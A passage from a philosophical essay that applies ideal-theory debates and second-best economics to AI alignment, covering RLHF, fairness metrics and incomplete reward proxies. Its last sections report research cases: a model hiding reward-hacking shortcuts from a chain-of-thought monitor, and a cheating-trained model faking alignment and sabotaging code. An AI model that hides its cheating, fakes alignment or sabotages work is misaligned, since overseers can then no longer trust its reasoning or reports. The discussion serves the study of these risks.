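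Ranking would still require the ideal if the ideal lay somewhere in the middle of the scale. A copy of the Mona Lisa can have too much blue or too little, and only the original shows how much is right. Principles of justice don't seem to work this way, since nobody thinks the right amount of oppression is above zero. Alignment seems to offer better examples. A chatbot can refuse too many requests or too few, so there is presumably a best refusal rate. But that rate depends on two more basic quantities, how much help refusals deny to users and how much harm they prevent. A developer who can weigh these can compare two refusal rates without knowing the best one.

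Wiens (2022), in *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, gives a version of the objection that does not involve measuring distances. In his model, an ideal theorist imagines several sets of principles, each in force under favourable circumstances, and judges the results by an *evaluative standard*, which specifies what matters and how much. The principles of the best imagined society become the ideal theory. A reformer might want to use these principles to rank two policies in an unjust society, but the right trade-offs may be different there. Where inequality is vast, for instance, it can be right to restrict certain freedoms in ways that would be wrong in a roughly equal society. So the reformer cannot assume that the ideal principles rank the two policies correctly, and can only find out by investigating which trade-offs suit the actual circumstances. But that investigation already ranks the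 policies, so checking the ranking against the ideal principles adds nothing.

Anthropic's constitution makes a trade-off of this kind by temporarily giving human oversight priority over Claude's own ethical judgment. The right balance might be different in a world where people could verify Claude's values, so a balance worked out for that world would have to be worked out again for this one.

Wiens leaves the ideal a smaller role as a constraint on rankings. Any ranking the reformer adopts should put the ideal society first among the favourable cases from which the theorist chose it. Other clear verdicts, including those about terrible societies, can constrain a ranking in the same way.

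### Replies from the defenders of ideal theory

Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, objects that Sen's examples would make a comparative theory as unnecessary as an account of perfect justice, because people can see that arbitrary arrest is unjust without either. People turn to theory when their judgments are shaky or conflict, for instance over whether arbitrary arrests make a society more unjust than widespread destitution does. Rawls's theory helps with questions like this because he ranks basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the position of the worst off. A society that violates basic liberties is therefore more unjust than one that respects them, however unequal the incomes in the second. Valentini concedes that Rawls does not say how to trade one basic liberty against another, but she regards this as unfinished work rather than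 a reason to abandon his approach.

She is right that Rawls's theory can rank imperfect societies. But it ranks them by the order of its principles, and a person could accept that order without picturing a society that satisfies all of them. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) makes the stronger claim that theorizing about real choices, including how to weigh principles against each other, requires a theory of perfect justice. The redundancy objection applies directly to this claim, because anyone who has the weights can already compare the options.

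Another of Valentini's arguments does concern the perfect case. Justice may have an upper limit, beyond which talk of a more just society makes no sense. If so, people need to know where it is to decide whether to keep reforming their society or preserve it as it is. This matters most to people who may already be near the limit, and AI developers are not currently in that position.

Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticized the 2015 version of Wiens's argument, and Wiens calls their criticisms "largely correct". He still resists their claim that we usually cannot say which society would be morally best without applying a moral or political theory. On this view, there is no evaluative standard separate from the ideal theory, and Rawls's principles could serve as both the standard and the theory. Wiens answers that this is circular, because someone who asked why they should accept Rawls's principles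 would learn only that a society governed by those principles satisfies them best.

The circle is a problem for anyone trying to justify the principles, but less so for someone who already accepts them on other grounds, such as how well they fit firm judgments about slavery and arrest, and wants to use them. But that person is ranking societies by principles, as Valentini does, and still has to ask whether the principles strike the right balance in bad circumstances.

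Erman and Möller have more success in separating the content of an ideal theory from the process of working it out. Wiens agrees that the process could be useful, as simple models are to scientists, because it lets people explore what their concepts imply. In Stemplowska's example, someone who wants to make an institution more democratic will find it easier to learn what democracy is by first setting aside that a secret ballot is impossible there and that information campaigns will be biased. She also imagines a physics laboratory with nine men for every woman, which has to decide whether to admit more men or more women. People whose ideal is equal numbers would admit women, and so would people whose ideal is enough women to prevent discrimination. They do not have to settle their disagreement, but each ideal helps its supporters make sense of a choice that already seemed right to them.

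Even so, the ideal is one aid to judgment among several, without the priority that Rawls claimed for it, and how much it helps depends on the case.

### A ranking with no best answer

RLHF puts comparative judgment to work on a large scale. The model that predicts people's choices between answers, called the reward model, usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

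P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time, and the same is true if they score 102 and 101. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability the formula assigns to the choices people actually made.

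The formula can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1 in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so people should prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

This scoring doesn't use a perfect answer. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the comparisons, so no particular score can mean "perfect". One of the available answers will score highest, but we find out which by comparing their scores, just as a surveyor finds the tallest mountain in a group by measuring them all.

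Another stage of training is more like the copying contest. Before using human comparisons, developers usually show the model examples of good answers and adjust it to make those answers more probable. The examples serve as the standard, and the model scores worse when it makes them less probable, even though developers don't assume the examples are perfect.

Bradley and Terry's formula makes the idealizing assumption that a single scale explains everyone's choices. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers from best to worst, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The method therefore relies on an assumption that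 can be false of real people, but it does not include a description of a perfect outcome.

### Pattison's argument from practice

Pattison argues that training of this kind is an example of non-ideal theory. Raters pick the better or less harmful answer without consulting any account of perfect justice. When a released chatbot encourages self-harm or produces hate speech, its developers patch it. Developers write policies that consist mostly of prohibitions, and they expect to revise them. Red-teamers try to provoke the worst answers they can, so developers measure progress largely by how far their systems have moved from disaster. Pattison pictures injustice as a pit with many ways out, rather than using the familiar image of justice as the highest peak in a range. In the 2026 version of the argument, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison concludes that alignment supplies "rare,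 high-stakes evidence against the priority of ideal theory".

The evidence is good against epistemic priority, which hardly anyone defends. It is also some evidence against methodological priority, because developers have improved their models without working out an ideal first. But much of the improvement Pattison cites is in resisting requests for toxic or dangerous text. These are easy cases, like slavery and arbitrary arrest, which Valentini says require no theory. Pattison also cannot compare these developers with others who trained similar models starting from an ideal. Pattison grants that models still answer moral questions inconsistently, sometimes depending on the language of the question. Pattison also grants that an ideal might help once AI systems have to plan over long periods, promote people's well-being or deal with deep moral conflicts.

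The success of RLHF is no evidence for or against explanatory priority. Suppose every rater has a perfect answer in mind and prefers whichever answer is closer to it. If an answer's score is −d, where d is its distance from the perfect answer, then an answer at distance 1 will beat an answer at distance 2 about 73% of the time, as before. The raters' choices would look the same if they simply found one answer better than the other, without comparing either to an ideal. The case against explanatory priority therefore still rests on the redundancy objection.

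Pattison also points out that models trained too long to avoid harm stop answering users' questions, and infers that such models learn to avoid bad outcomes instead of aiming at a perfect one. That seems right, but the same example illustrates the constraint that Wiens allows. A ranking that puts a silent chatbot first is wrong, and a rough idea of what a good assistant is like would be enough to show this. But a comparison would also show it, since a useful reply to a harmless question is obviously better than a refusal.

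### What the raters bring with them

Raters don't need an ideal, but they do need some idea of what makes an answer better. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles their judgments might play. Raters might extend the designers' judgments, provide independent evidence about some moral, social or other fact, or have their own authority.

If raters extend the designers' judgments, the standard existed before the comparisons, in the designers' instructions or in their heads. If raters provide evidence, they can all be wrong together. Suppose 73% of them prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. The reward model will learn to score the false answer one point higher, and hiring more raters of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. Developers can't detect the mistake by checking the formula's fit, because the formula fits perfectly.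 Treating raters as authorities would remove this kind of error, but that makes sense for judging an answer's tone, not for judging whether two medicines are safe to take together.

Correcting a shared error requires information from outside the comparisons. Kenton and colleagues could tell when their model was misleading its judge because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. They could use those answers as a standard without defining a perfect mathematician. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment should target a broader kind of standard instead of preferences, namely norms suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They think everyone with a stake should help negotiate those norms. People already judge doctors and accountants in roughly this way without having agreed on what a perfect one would be like.

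### Answers and motives

A more serious gap in Pattison's case is that raters compare answers, while much of alignment concerns the reasons behind them. Two models could give identical answers in every comparison, one because it is disposed to be honest and the other because it has learned that honest answers earn high scores. Their scores would be equal, so the formula would give each a 50% chance of being preferred, yet they might behave very differently when nobody is rating them. Researchers who worry mainly about AI systems taking over care most about this difference.

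Sen's approach can accommodate the difference between a model that is honest when unobserved and one that is honest only under observation, because we can see why the first is better without picturing a perfect model. Developers lack evidence about which kind of model they have, and a method that compares only answers cannot supply it. The method's success therefore shows at most that developers can rank answers without an ideal.

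### Written descriptions of good character

Pattison's claim that developers do not state an ideal was easier to defend in early 2025. Some companies were already training models on written principles, and Pattison examines two of their methods. In Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, a model criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers using principles from a list of 16, which the researchers said they chose "in an ad hoc manner for research purposes". In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, a model received the relevant safety rules along with a problematic request, and a second model judged its answer by those rules. Pattison counts both methods as non-ideal because the principles were vague or narrow, concerned harm more than good, and were open to revision. Pattison adds that an ideal contributes nothing to a list of principles that are each valuable separately.

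Pattison's account does not fit Anthropic's 2026 constitution, whose description of Claude's character gives a positive picture of a good agent that readers can compare with a real model. The account fits OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, better. That document sorted its guidance into broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviours, which can help a rater choose between two answers without describing a perfect model.

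At least one developer, Anthropic, now states an ideal. This does not support methodological priority, because Anthropic had trained several generations of Claude before it wrote the 2026 document, which drew on experience with imperfect models. Describing a character is also more practical than listing correct answers. As Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, nobody can enumerate all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model in order to reach a fully aligned end state.

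It is less clear whether the description helps anyone rank two answers. A defender of the redundancy objection would say that answers should be ranked by honesty, care and respect for oversight, with rules about which comes first, and that the portrait of Claude only presents these criteria. That may correctly explain why one answer is better. But people can often recognize a likeness more easily than they can describe it. Someone choosing between two replies to a grieving user might choose well by asking what an honest and caring person would say, even if nobody could specify how to weigh honesty against comfort. The ideal would then help them find the better reply, even if it isn't what makes that reply better.

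Developers could test this by giving one group of raters the description of character and another a list of the same values with explicit priorities. Both groups would compare the same pairs of difficult answers, and developers would check which group agrees more often with people who have studied the cases at length.

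## The theory of second best

When an ideal is out of reach, copying as many of its features as possible can go wrong, as Sen's mixture of red and white wine suggests. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, proves a theorem that makes this point precise. Economists had already proved that perfectly competitive markets are *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no change could benefit anyone without harming someone else. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when an economy cannot meet one condition of this ideal, the best option left, called the *second best*, need not resemble the ideal. No real economy is perfectly competitive, so the earlier proof does not imply that governments should make each market as competitive as they can.

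### The theorem

Suppose an economy produces n goods in quantities x_1 to x_n. A function F(x_1, …, x_n) gives total welfare, and the equation G(x_1, …, x_n) = 0 describes the combinations that the economy can produce. F_i is the rate at which welfare rises with more of good i, and G_i is the rate at which making more of good i uses up productive capacity. At the best combination,

F_i / F_n = G_i / G_n

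for every good i. The left side is how much of good n people would give up for a little more of good i. The right side is how much of good n producers must give up to make it. If a pound of apples is worth three pounds of bananas to consumers but costs only two to produce, making more apples would raise welfare.

Now suppose some obstacle breaks the condition for good 1, so that F_1/F_n = k · G_1/G_n, where k is not 1. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, works through what happens to the other conditions. The obstacle acts as a second constraint, and at the best combination that satisfies both constraints,

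F_i / F_n = (βG_i + μH_i) / (βG_n + μH_n)

Here β and μ measure how much each constraint reduces welfare at the margin, and H_i is the rate at which the broken condition shifts as the quantity of good i increases. The formula reduces to the original one if μ is zero, meaning the obstacle does not reduce welfare at the margin, or if H_i and H_n are in the same proportion as G_i and G_n. Otherwise the economy should depart from the original condition for good i, even though nothing prevents it from meeting that condition. In Lipsey and Lancaster's words, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

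The terms in H appear because a decision about one good now has side effects on the broken condition. Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, imagines an economy in which apples and bananas sell for what they cost to produce, but a monopolist charges $3 for a coconut that costs $1.50, so people buy too few coconuts. Suppose bananas cost $1 a pound, people eat them as a substitute for coconuts, and a tax of one cent a pound leads people to buy 100 fewer pounds of bananas and 10 more coconuts. The bananas they give up were worth at most a cent a pound more to them than they cost to grow, so the loss is at most $1. Each extra coconut is worth about $3 and costs $1.50, so the gain is about $15, and the government should tax bananas. If people liked to eat the two together, it should subsidize bananas instead.

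### A monopoly that limits pollution

A single market can show how large the damage from a well-meant reform can be. Suppose people will buy Q units of a product at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes pollution damage of 40, which the maker does not pay for. The full cost of a unit is 60, so output should rise until the last unit is worth exactly 60 to its buyer, which happens at Q = 40. Total welfare is the value of the units to buyers minus their full cost:

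W = (100Q − Q²/2) − 60Q = 40Q − Q²/2

At an output of 40, welfare is 800.

A monopolist ignores the pollution but restricts output to keep the price up. Selling one more unit adds about 100 − 2Q to revenue. Profit is highest where this equals the private cost of 20, which is also at Q = 40, so the monopolist chooses the best output by accident. If the government introduces competition, the price falls to 20 and output rises to 80. Buyers gain 3,200 in total, but the pollution does 3,200 of damage, so welfare is 0.

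If the government instead taxes pollution at 40 per unit and leaves the monopoly alone, the monopolist's cost rises to 60, output falls to 20, and welfare falls to 600.

| | Pollution unpriced | Pollution taxed at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Output 40, welfare 800 | Output 20, welfare 600 |
| Competition | Output 80, welfare 0 | Output 40, welfare 800 |

A perfect market has neither monopoly nor unpriced pollution. An economy with only one of these faults is closer to this ideal than an economy with both, but in this example fixing either fault alone lowers welfare, because each was offsetting the other. If the pollution did less than 20 of damage per unit, competition alone would raise welfare. A description of the perfect market does not include the amount of damage, so a reformer has to find it by studying the actual market.

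### From markets to ideals in general

The proof does not require x_1 to x_n to be goods, and Wiens lets them stand for values such as freedom, equality and security. F then ranks possible societies, and G limits how far a society can combine these values. If a society cannot strike the ideal balance between two of them, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between the others. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* applies the same model to rational belief and to the way researchers divide their work.

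Most philosophers have used simpler cases. In Robert Goodin's example, a buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. The buyer may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford shares two of the ideal car's three features and the Mercedes shares none. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, adapt David Estlund's medical example to a patient who needs one pill for a heart condition and another to control the first pill's severe side effects. If the pharmacy has run out of one, taking the other alone may be a bad idea. By contrast, a patient who needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes should take whichever is available. Estlund uses the term *fallacy of approximation* for the mistake of inferring that it must be better to satisfy more of an ideal's conditions than fewer.

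Hammerton and Patra point out that such cases do not follow from Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, because its proof requires quantities that vary smoothly, and a car's colour does not. They give another example of how approximation can fail. A saver's ideal is to put $1,000 into a retirement fund, but she has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, she should contribute the $900. If it instead pays a single bonus for contributions of $1,000 or more, she may do better to contribute nothing.

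So the philosophical lesson is broader than the theorem and rests on the examples rather than the proof. In the saver example, anyone who knows about the threshold can see that getting close is worthless. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem adds something the examples do not because, as Wiens stresses, it covers cases without thresholds, where small changes have small effects and approximation looks safe.

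### What the theorem leaves open

Lipsey and Lancaster sometimes overstated their result, writing in one passage that the second best is achieved "only by departing from all other optimum conditions". Wiens corrects this by noting that meeting the remaining conditions can still achieve the second best, though it does not always do so. It does, for instance, if welfare and production are both *separable*, which means roughly that each good's effect does not depend on the amounts of the others. Economists regard this as a special case in an economy with thousands of products, but it may be more common elsewhere. Hammerton and Patra imagine a drinker whom experts advise to attend Alcoholics Anonymous, avoid drinking companions and get rid of the whisky. If the nearest meeting is too far away, doing the other two still seems sensible.

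The theorem does not apply to every obstacle. Wiens shows that if a society merely cannot raise equality above some level, the conditions for balancing its other values against each other stay the same, though it may end up with more of some of them. The theorem applies when an obstacle distorts a trade-off, as the monopolist does by charging twice what a coconut costs.

The theorem also does not show how often approximation fails, only that it can. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when policymakers can achieve neither the first best nor the second best, meeting the ideal conditions one by one is the best policy under quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this and restates the original theory's finding that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with its context. A reformer who knows nothing about the context might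 still treat approximation as a default, but would need evidence that harmful interactions are rare or small in the field concerned, and the theorem provides no evidence for or against this.

### Changing the description or the measure

A defender of ideals can answer that the reformer in the pollution case copied the wrong ideal. Competition matters because it usually makes prices reflect costs, so the ideal is a market in which buyers pay the full cost of what they buy. The monopolist's price of 60 already equals the full cost, so on this description there was nothing to reform.

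The same reply can be made in politics. *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (Blog of the APA, 2023) applies the theorem to a dispute over whether Rawls's method can deal with racial injustice. Tommie Shelby thinks it can, whereas Charles Mills thinks non-ideal theory should be separated from ideal theory. Affirmative action departs from the ideal if the ideal is a society that takes no notice of race, but it may bring the ideal nearer if the ideal is a society in which race does not limit anyone's prospects.

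Redescribing the ideal is legitimate, but the better description often becomes obvious only after someone has worked out what was wrong with the original one. Until an economist calculates that the monopoly is limiting pollution, "competition" looks like a good description of what is ideal about a perfect market.

The other reply is to keep the ideal and measure distance from it in terms of what fundamentally matters. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, supposes that basic goods each make a separate contribution to total value and that more of each is always better. Then the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal, measured in basic goods. Other measures can mislead. If the ideal level of some quantity is 7 but only levels below 6 are possible, the best available level might be 2, and getting as close to 7 as possible would be a mistake.

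Basic goods may not be separable. In Wiens's model, freedom has no value in a society without any security, which some people will find plausible. If values interact in this way, overall value is the only safe measure of distance, and the defender faces the redundancy objection again.

### Wiens on aiming at an ideal

Several philosophers have used the theorem to argue that an ideal should not serve as a target. They argue that because ideal theorists assume conditions that do not hold, we should not necessarily try to satisfy the resulting principles. Wiens thinks this misreads the theorem. The "optimum conditions" in Lipsey and Lancaster's proof are the results of analysing the model, not its assumptions. In Rawls's theory, they correspond to his principles of justice rather than to the assumption that society is closed to outsiders. The theorem therefore applies if a society fails to satisfy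 one of the principles, such as equal basic liberties, not merely because real societies have neighbours. A society that fails to satisfy one principle should not necessarily try to satisfy the others.

By this standard, the pollution example is not strictly an instance of the theorem, because the theorem covers only unreachable outcomes, and the absence of monopoly and of unpriced pollution are assumptions under which markets are efficient. The arithmetic still shows that restoring one assumption without the other can do harm. A critic would need a separate argument to show that the same is true of Rawls's assumptions.

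A critic who wants to use the theorem against a target must therefore first show that some part of the ideal will remain unrealized. Wiens knows of no evidence that this is true of political ideals in general, so he concludes that the theorem does not refute the practice of aiming at them. But defenders often say that an ideal is worth pursuing even if nobody will ever reach it, because coming closer is an improvement, and the theorem shows that they cannot simply assume this.

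Wiens describes two ways to defend a target without this assumption. Its supporters can give evidence that people are likely enough to realize the ideal in full, which requires a causal account of what keeps the present arrangement in place and which interventions would change it. Or they can predict the likely result of pursuing the ideal, even if the effort falls short, and show that it is better than the feasible alternatives. He adds that this comparison would make the ideal redundant as a guide to what to aim for.

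Changing the damage in the pollution example to 30 per unit shows what such an analysis involves. Welfare is then 1,200 a year under the monopoly, 800 under competition without a pollution tax, and 1,250 under competition with a tax of 30. The complete reform therefore raises welfare by 50 a year. But if the government introduces competition one year before the tax, welfare falls by 400 in that year, and the complete reform takes eight years to make up the loss. Whether to start depends on how soon the tax is likely to pass, and estimating that requires knowledge of legislators and lobbyists rather than of perfect markets.

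### Fair algorithms

Machine learning has had a version of this problem for years. Banks, employers and courts use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole, and researchers have tried to make these decisions fair. Fazelpour and Lipton describe the usual procedure in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. Researchers start from an idea of how decisions would be made in a fair world, choose a numerical measure of the gap between that ideal and actual decisions, and adjust the algorithm to reduce it. Decisions in a fair world might ignore sex and race, so researchers remove those attributes from the data. Or the same proportion of each group might receive a favourable decision, which is called *demographic parity*.

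Some algorithms are designed to achieve both. They use attributes such as sex during training to equalize the groups' results, but cannot use them when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) examined such algorithms, partly with data from graduate admissions to a computer science programme. An algorithm that could not use an applicant's sex relied on attributes correlated with it, such as the applicant's subfield. It reached parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields with more men, such as machine learning. This disadvantaged women applying in machine learning, where women were scarcest.

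A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply. In each field, the university's usual criteria admit 40% of women and 60% of men, because the women had fewer opportunities earlier on. The algorithm has to equalize the overall admission rates of women and men without knowing anyone's sex or changing the number of places. If it can adjust admission rates only by field, it has to raise the rate in human-computer interaction by 25 percentage points and lower the rate in machine learning by the same amount.

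| Applicants | Number | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 140 | 56 | 91 |
| Women, machine learning | 60 | 24 | 9 |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 60 | 36 | 51 |
| Men, machine learning | 140 | 84 | 49 |
| All women | 200 | 80 | 100 |
| All men | 200 | 120 | 100 |

The overall admission rates are now equal, but women in machine learning have lost most of their places and men in human-computer interaction have gained some. If the university could take sex into account, it could admit half of each of the four groups, and women in machine learning would get 30 places. In a just world, admissions might well ignore sex and also produce equal rates. In our world, where earlier opportunities were unequal, imposing both features harms some of the people the policy is meant to help. The 2018 result comes from running an algorithm on one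 programme's data, so it does not show how often real institutions have caused this harm.

Fazelpour and Lipton attribute the problem to measures that detect a gap but not its cause. In American higher education, the gaps between white and Asian students and between white and Black students both violate demographic parity. Asian students are well represented despite a history of discrimination against them, while discrimination helps explain why Black students are underrepresented. An algorithm that enforces parity treats both gaps as the same kind of fault. Parity also fails to rule out injustices that do not involve a comparison between groups, since a judge who denies parole to every defendant regardless of the facts satisfies it.

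Researchers have also proved that several popular measures of fairness generally cannot all be satisfied at once. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret this as a sign that a single decision-maker who controls only an algorithm's predictions cannot make an unjust world match the ideal in every respect. Closing one gap between the world and the ideal may widen another, so someone has to decide which gaps matter most in each case.

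Daniel Estrada, in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, suggests that researchers keep producing such measures partly because the field mixes disciplines. A philosopher and a programmer can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and work together on a formula for it, but deciding what fairness requires in a range of real cases is much harder. Estrada also thinks that abstract ideals suit an industry that funds much of the research, because they draw attention away from labour conditions and the wider uses of the technology. This account of the incentives is plausible, but Estrada offers no data to test it, and a measure that researchers adopted for poor reasons could still be a good one.

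Fazelpour and Lipton still consider the measures useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation. They object to treating a good score as proof of fairness, as the hiring company Pymetrics did when it called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone. They want designers to find out what causes a disparity, who is responsible for correcting it, and how changing the algorithm would affect people over time before they change it. For example, a bank that equalizes approval rates by making loans that borrowers cannot repay may leave those borrowers with worse credit than before. Wiens puts the same causal and comparative questions to defenders of political ideals.

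## Partly aligned systems and second-best effects

A government that breaks up a monopoly without taxing its pollution can leave people worse off, even though the market then has one fault instead of two. Similarly, an AI system that pursues some of what people value may do more harm than one that pursues none of it, although it is closer to the alignment ideal.

### Objectives that leave something out

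*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this risk. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

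The smallest case has two attributes, a and b. Suppose the world's true value is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, and a + b can be at most 10. The proxy rewards only a. The world starts with 4 of each, so 2 units of resources are unused.

| a (the proxy) | b (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
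| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The robot first uses the spare resources to increase a, which raises both the proxy and the true value. After that, it can increase a only by taking from b. When a reaches 8 and b falls to 2, the true value is back to 2.77, where it would have stayed if the robot had done nothing. From there it falls without limit as b approaches zero. The proxy correctly reflects that people want more of a, but it leaves out b.

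Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every incomplete proxy leads to this result under two conditions. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when each attribute matters less the more of it there already is. If the true value were a + b instead, moving resources from b to a would not lower it, and the robot would raise it from 8 to 10. The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough for the loss to outweigh the gains. If something kept b from falling below 3, the robot would stop at a = 7 and b = 3, which is better than where it started.

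When both conditions hold, adding attributes to the proxy does not prevent eventual harm unless the list is complete. A proxy that includes 99 of 100 attributes can still lead the robot to deplete the one left out. But the theorem is about a robot that optimizes without stopping, and it does not specify when the harm will occur. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the model's accuracy rose at first and fell only later in training, much like the true value in the table.

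The theorem also assumes that the robot may change anything and that nobody revises the proxy. If the robot had to leave b as it found it, it would stop at a = 6 and b = 4. This is hard to enforce in practice because designers would have to protect many attributes they may not know about. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy. At a = 6 and b = 4, a small increase in b adds 1/4 per unit, while a small increase in a adds only 1/6, so they should switch the reward to b and stop the robot when both equal 5, where the value reaches its maximum of 3.22. This works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If it might destroy a large amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

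To update the proxy, people need to know which attribute currently matters more, but not that 5 and 5 is the best possible division. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is therefore closer to Sen's comparative approach than to working out the ideal first, although it relies on people noticing the change in b.

### Weakening a reward on purpose

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. An ideal contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee, describe or verify everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating each gap as an accident.

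In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a worker has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them, it may be best to weaken the reward for the measurable tasks. A school that pays teachers by their students' test scores encourages them to spend time on test practice instead of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the students better. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

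The numbers in the table illustrate the result. Suppose a teacher divides ten hours between test practice, a, and creative problem-solving, b. The students' benefit is ln a + ln b, and the teacher cares about it as much as they do. On a fixed salary, the teacher spends five hours on each, for a benefit of 3.22. If the school adds a bonus worth 0.375 for each hour of test practice, the teacher spends eight hours on test practice and two on problem-solving, and the benefit falls to 2.77. An ideal contract would fully reward both tasks. Since the school cannot reward problem-solving, it does better not to reward test practice either, which is the pattern in Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem.

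Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this argument to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for arriving quickly and hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers, so designers may need to weaken the reward for speed. But the comparison with teachers is limited, because weakening a reward helps only if the agent has some other reason to do the unmeasured task. A teacher on a fixed salary still has reasons to teach creative thinking, but a robot rewarded for only one thing will sacrifice others to get it, however small the reward, because it has no reason to preserve them.

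In language models, earlier training can provide some of that support. Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its earlier behavior, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. If the earlier model already did the unmeasured task reasonably well, the penalty helps maintain that performance, much as the teacher's own motives do.

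Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest social norms as another source of support. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract never mentions vases, because law and custom supply the terms it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult norms in this way. They don't think designers could simply write the norms into the reward, since it may be right to break the vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

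### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. A perfectly aligned model would not cheat, so its reasoning would contain no plans to do so. But if developers suppress such plans in the reasoning of a model that still cheats, they lose a way of catching the cheating.

Google in effect tested this when it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini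 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the model by its wording would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more and hiding it more often.

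This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. The quoted comparison does not measure the cheating itself, which might have increased anyway. The missing condition was a monitor that could recognize a shortcut whether or not the model wrote about it. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

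Earlier work suggests that the amount of training matters. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used one language model to read another's reasoning and detect cheating on programming tasks. Making the monitor's verdict part of the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents, as long as the researchers applied only a little optimization. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may later stop detecting cheating, because training also rewards the cheating that the monitor misses.

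### Permission to cheat

Another group of experiments produced a benefit by departing further from the ideal. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research took a language model that had only been pretrained and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used to train its models. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When they used it as a coding assistant, it attempted sabotage, including sabotage of the code for their study.

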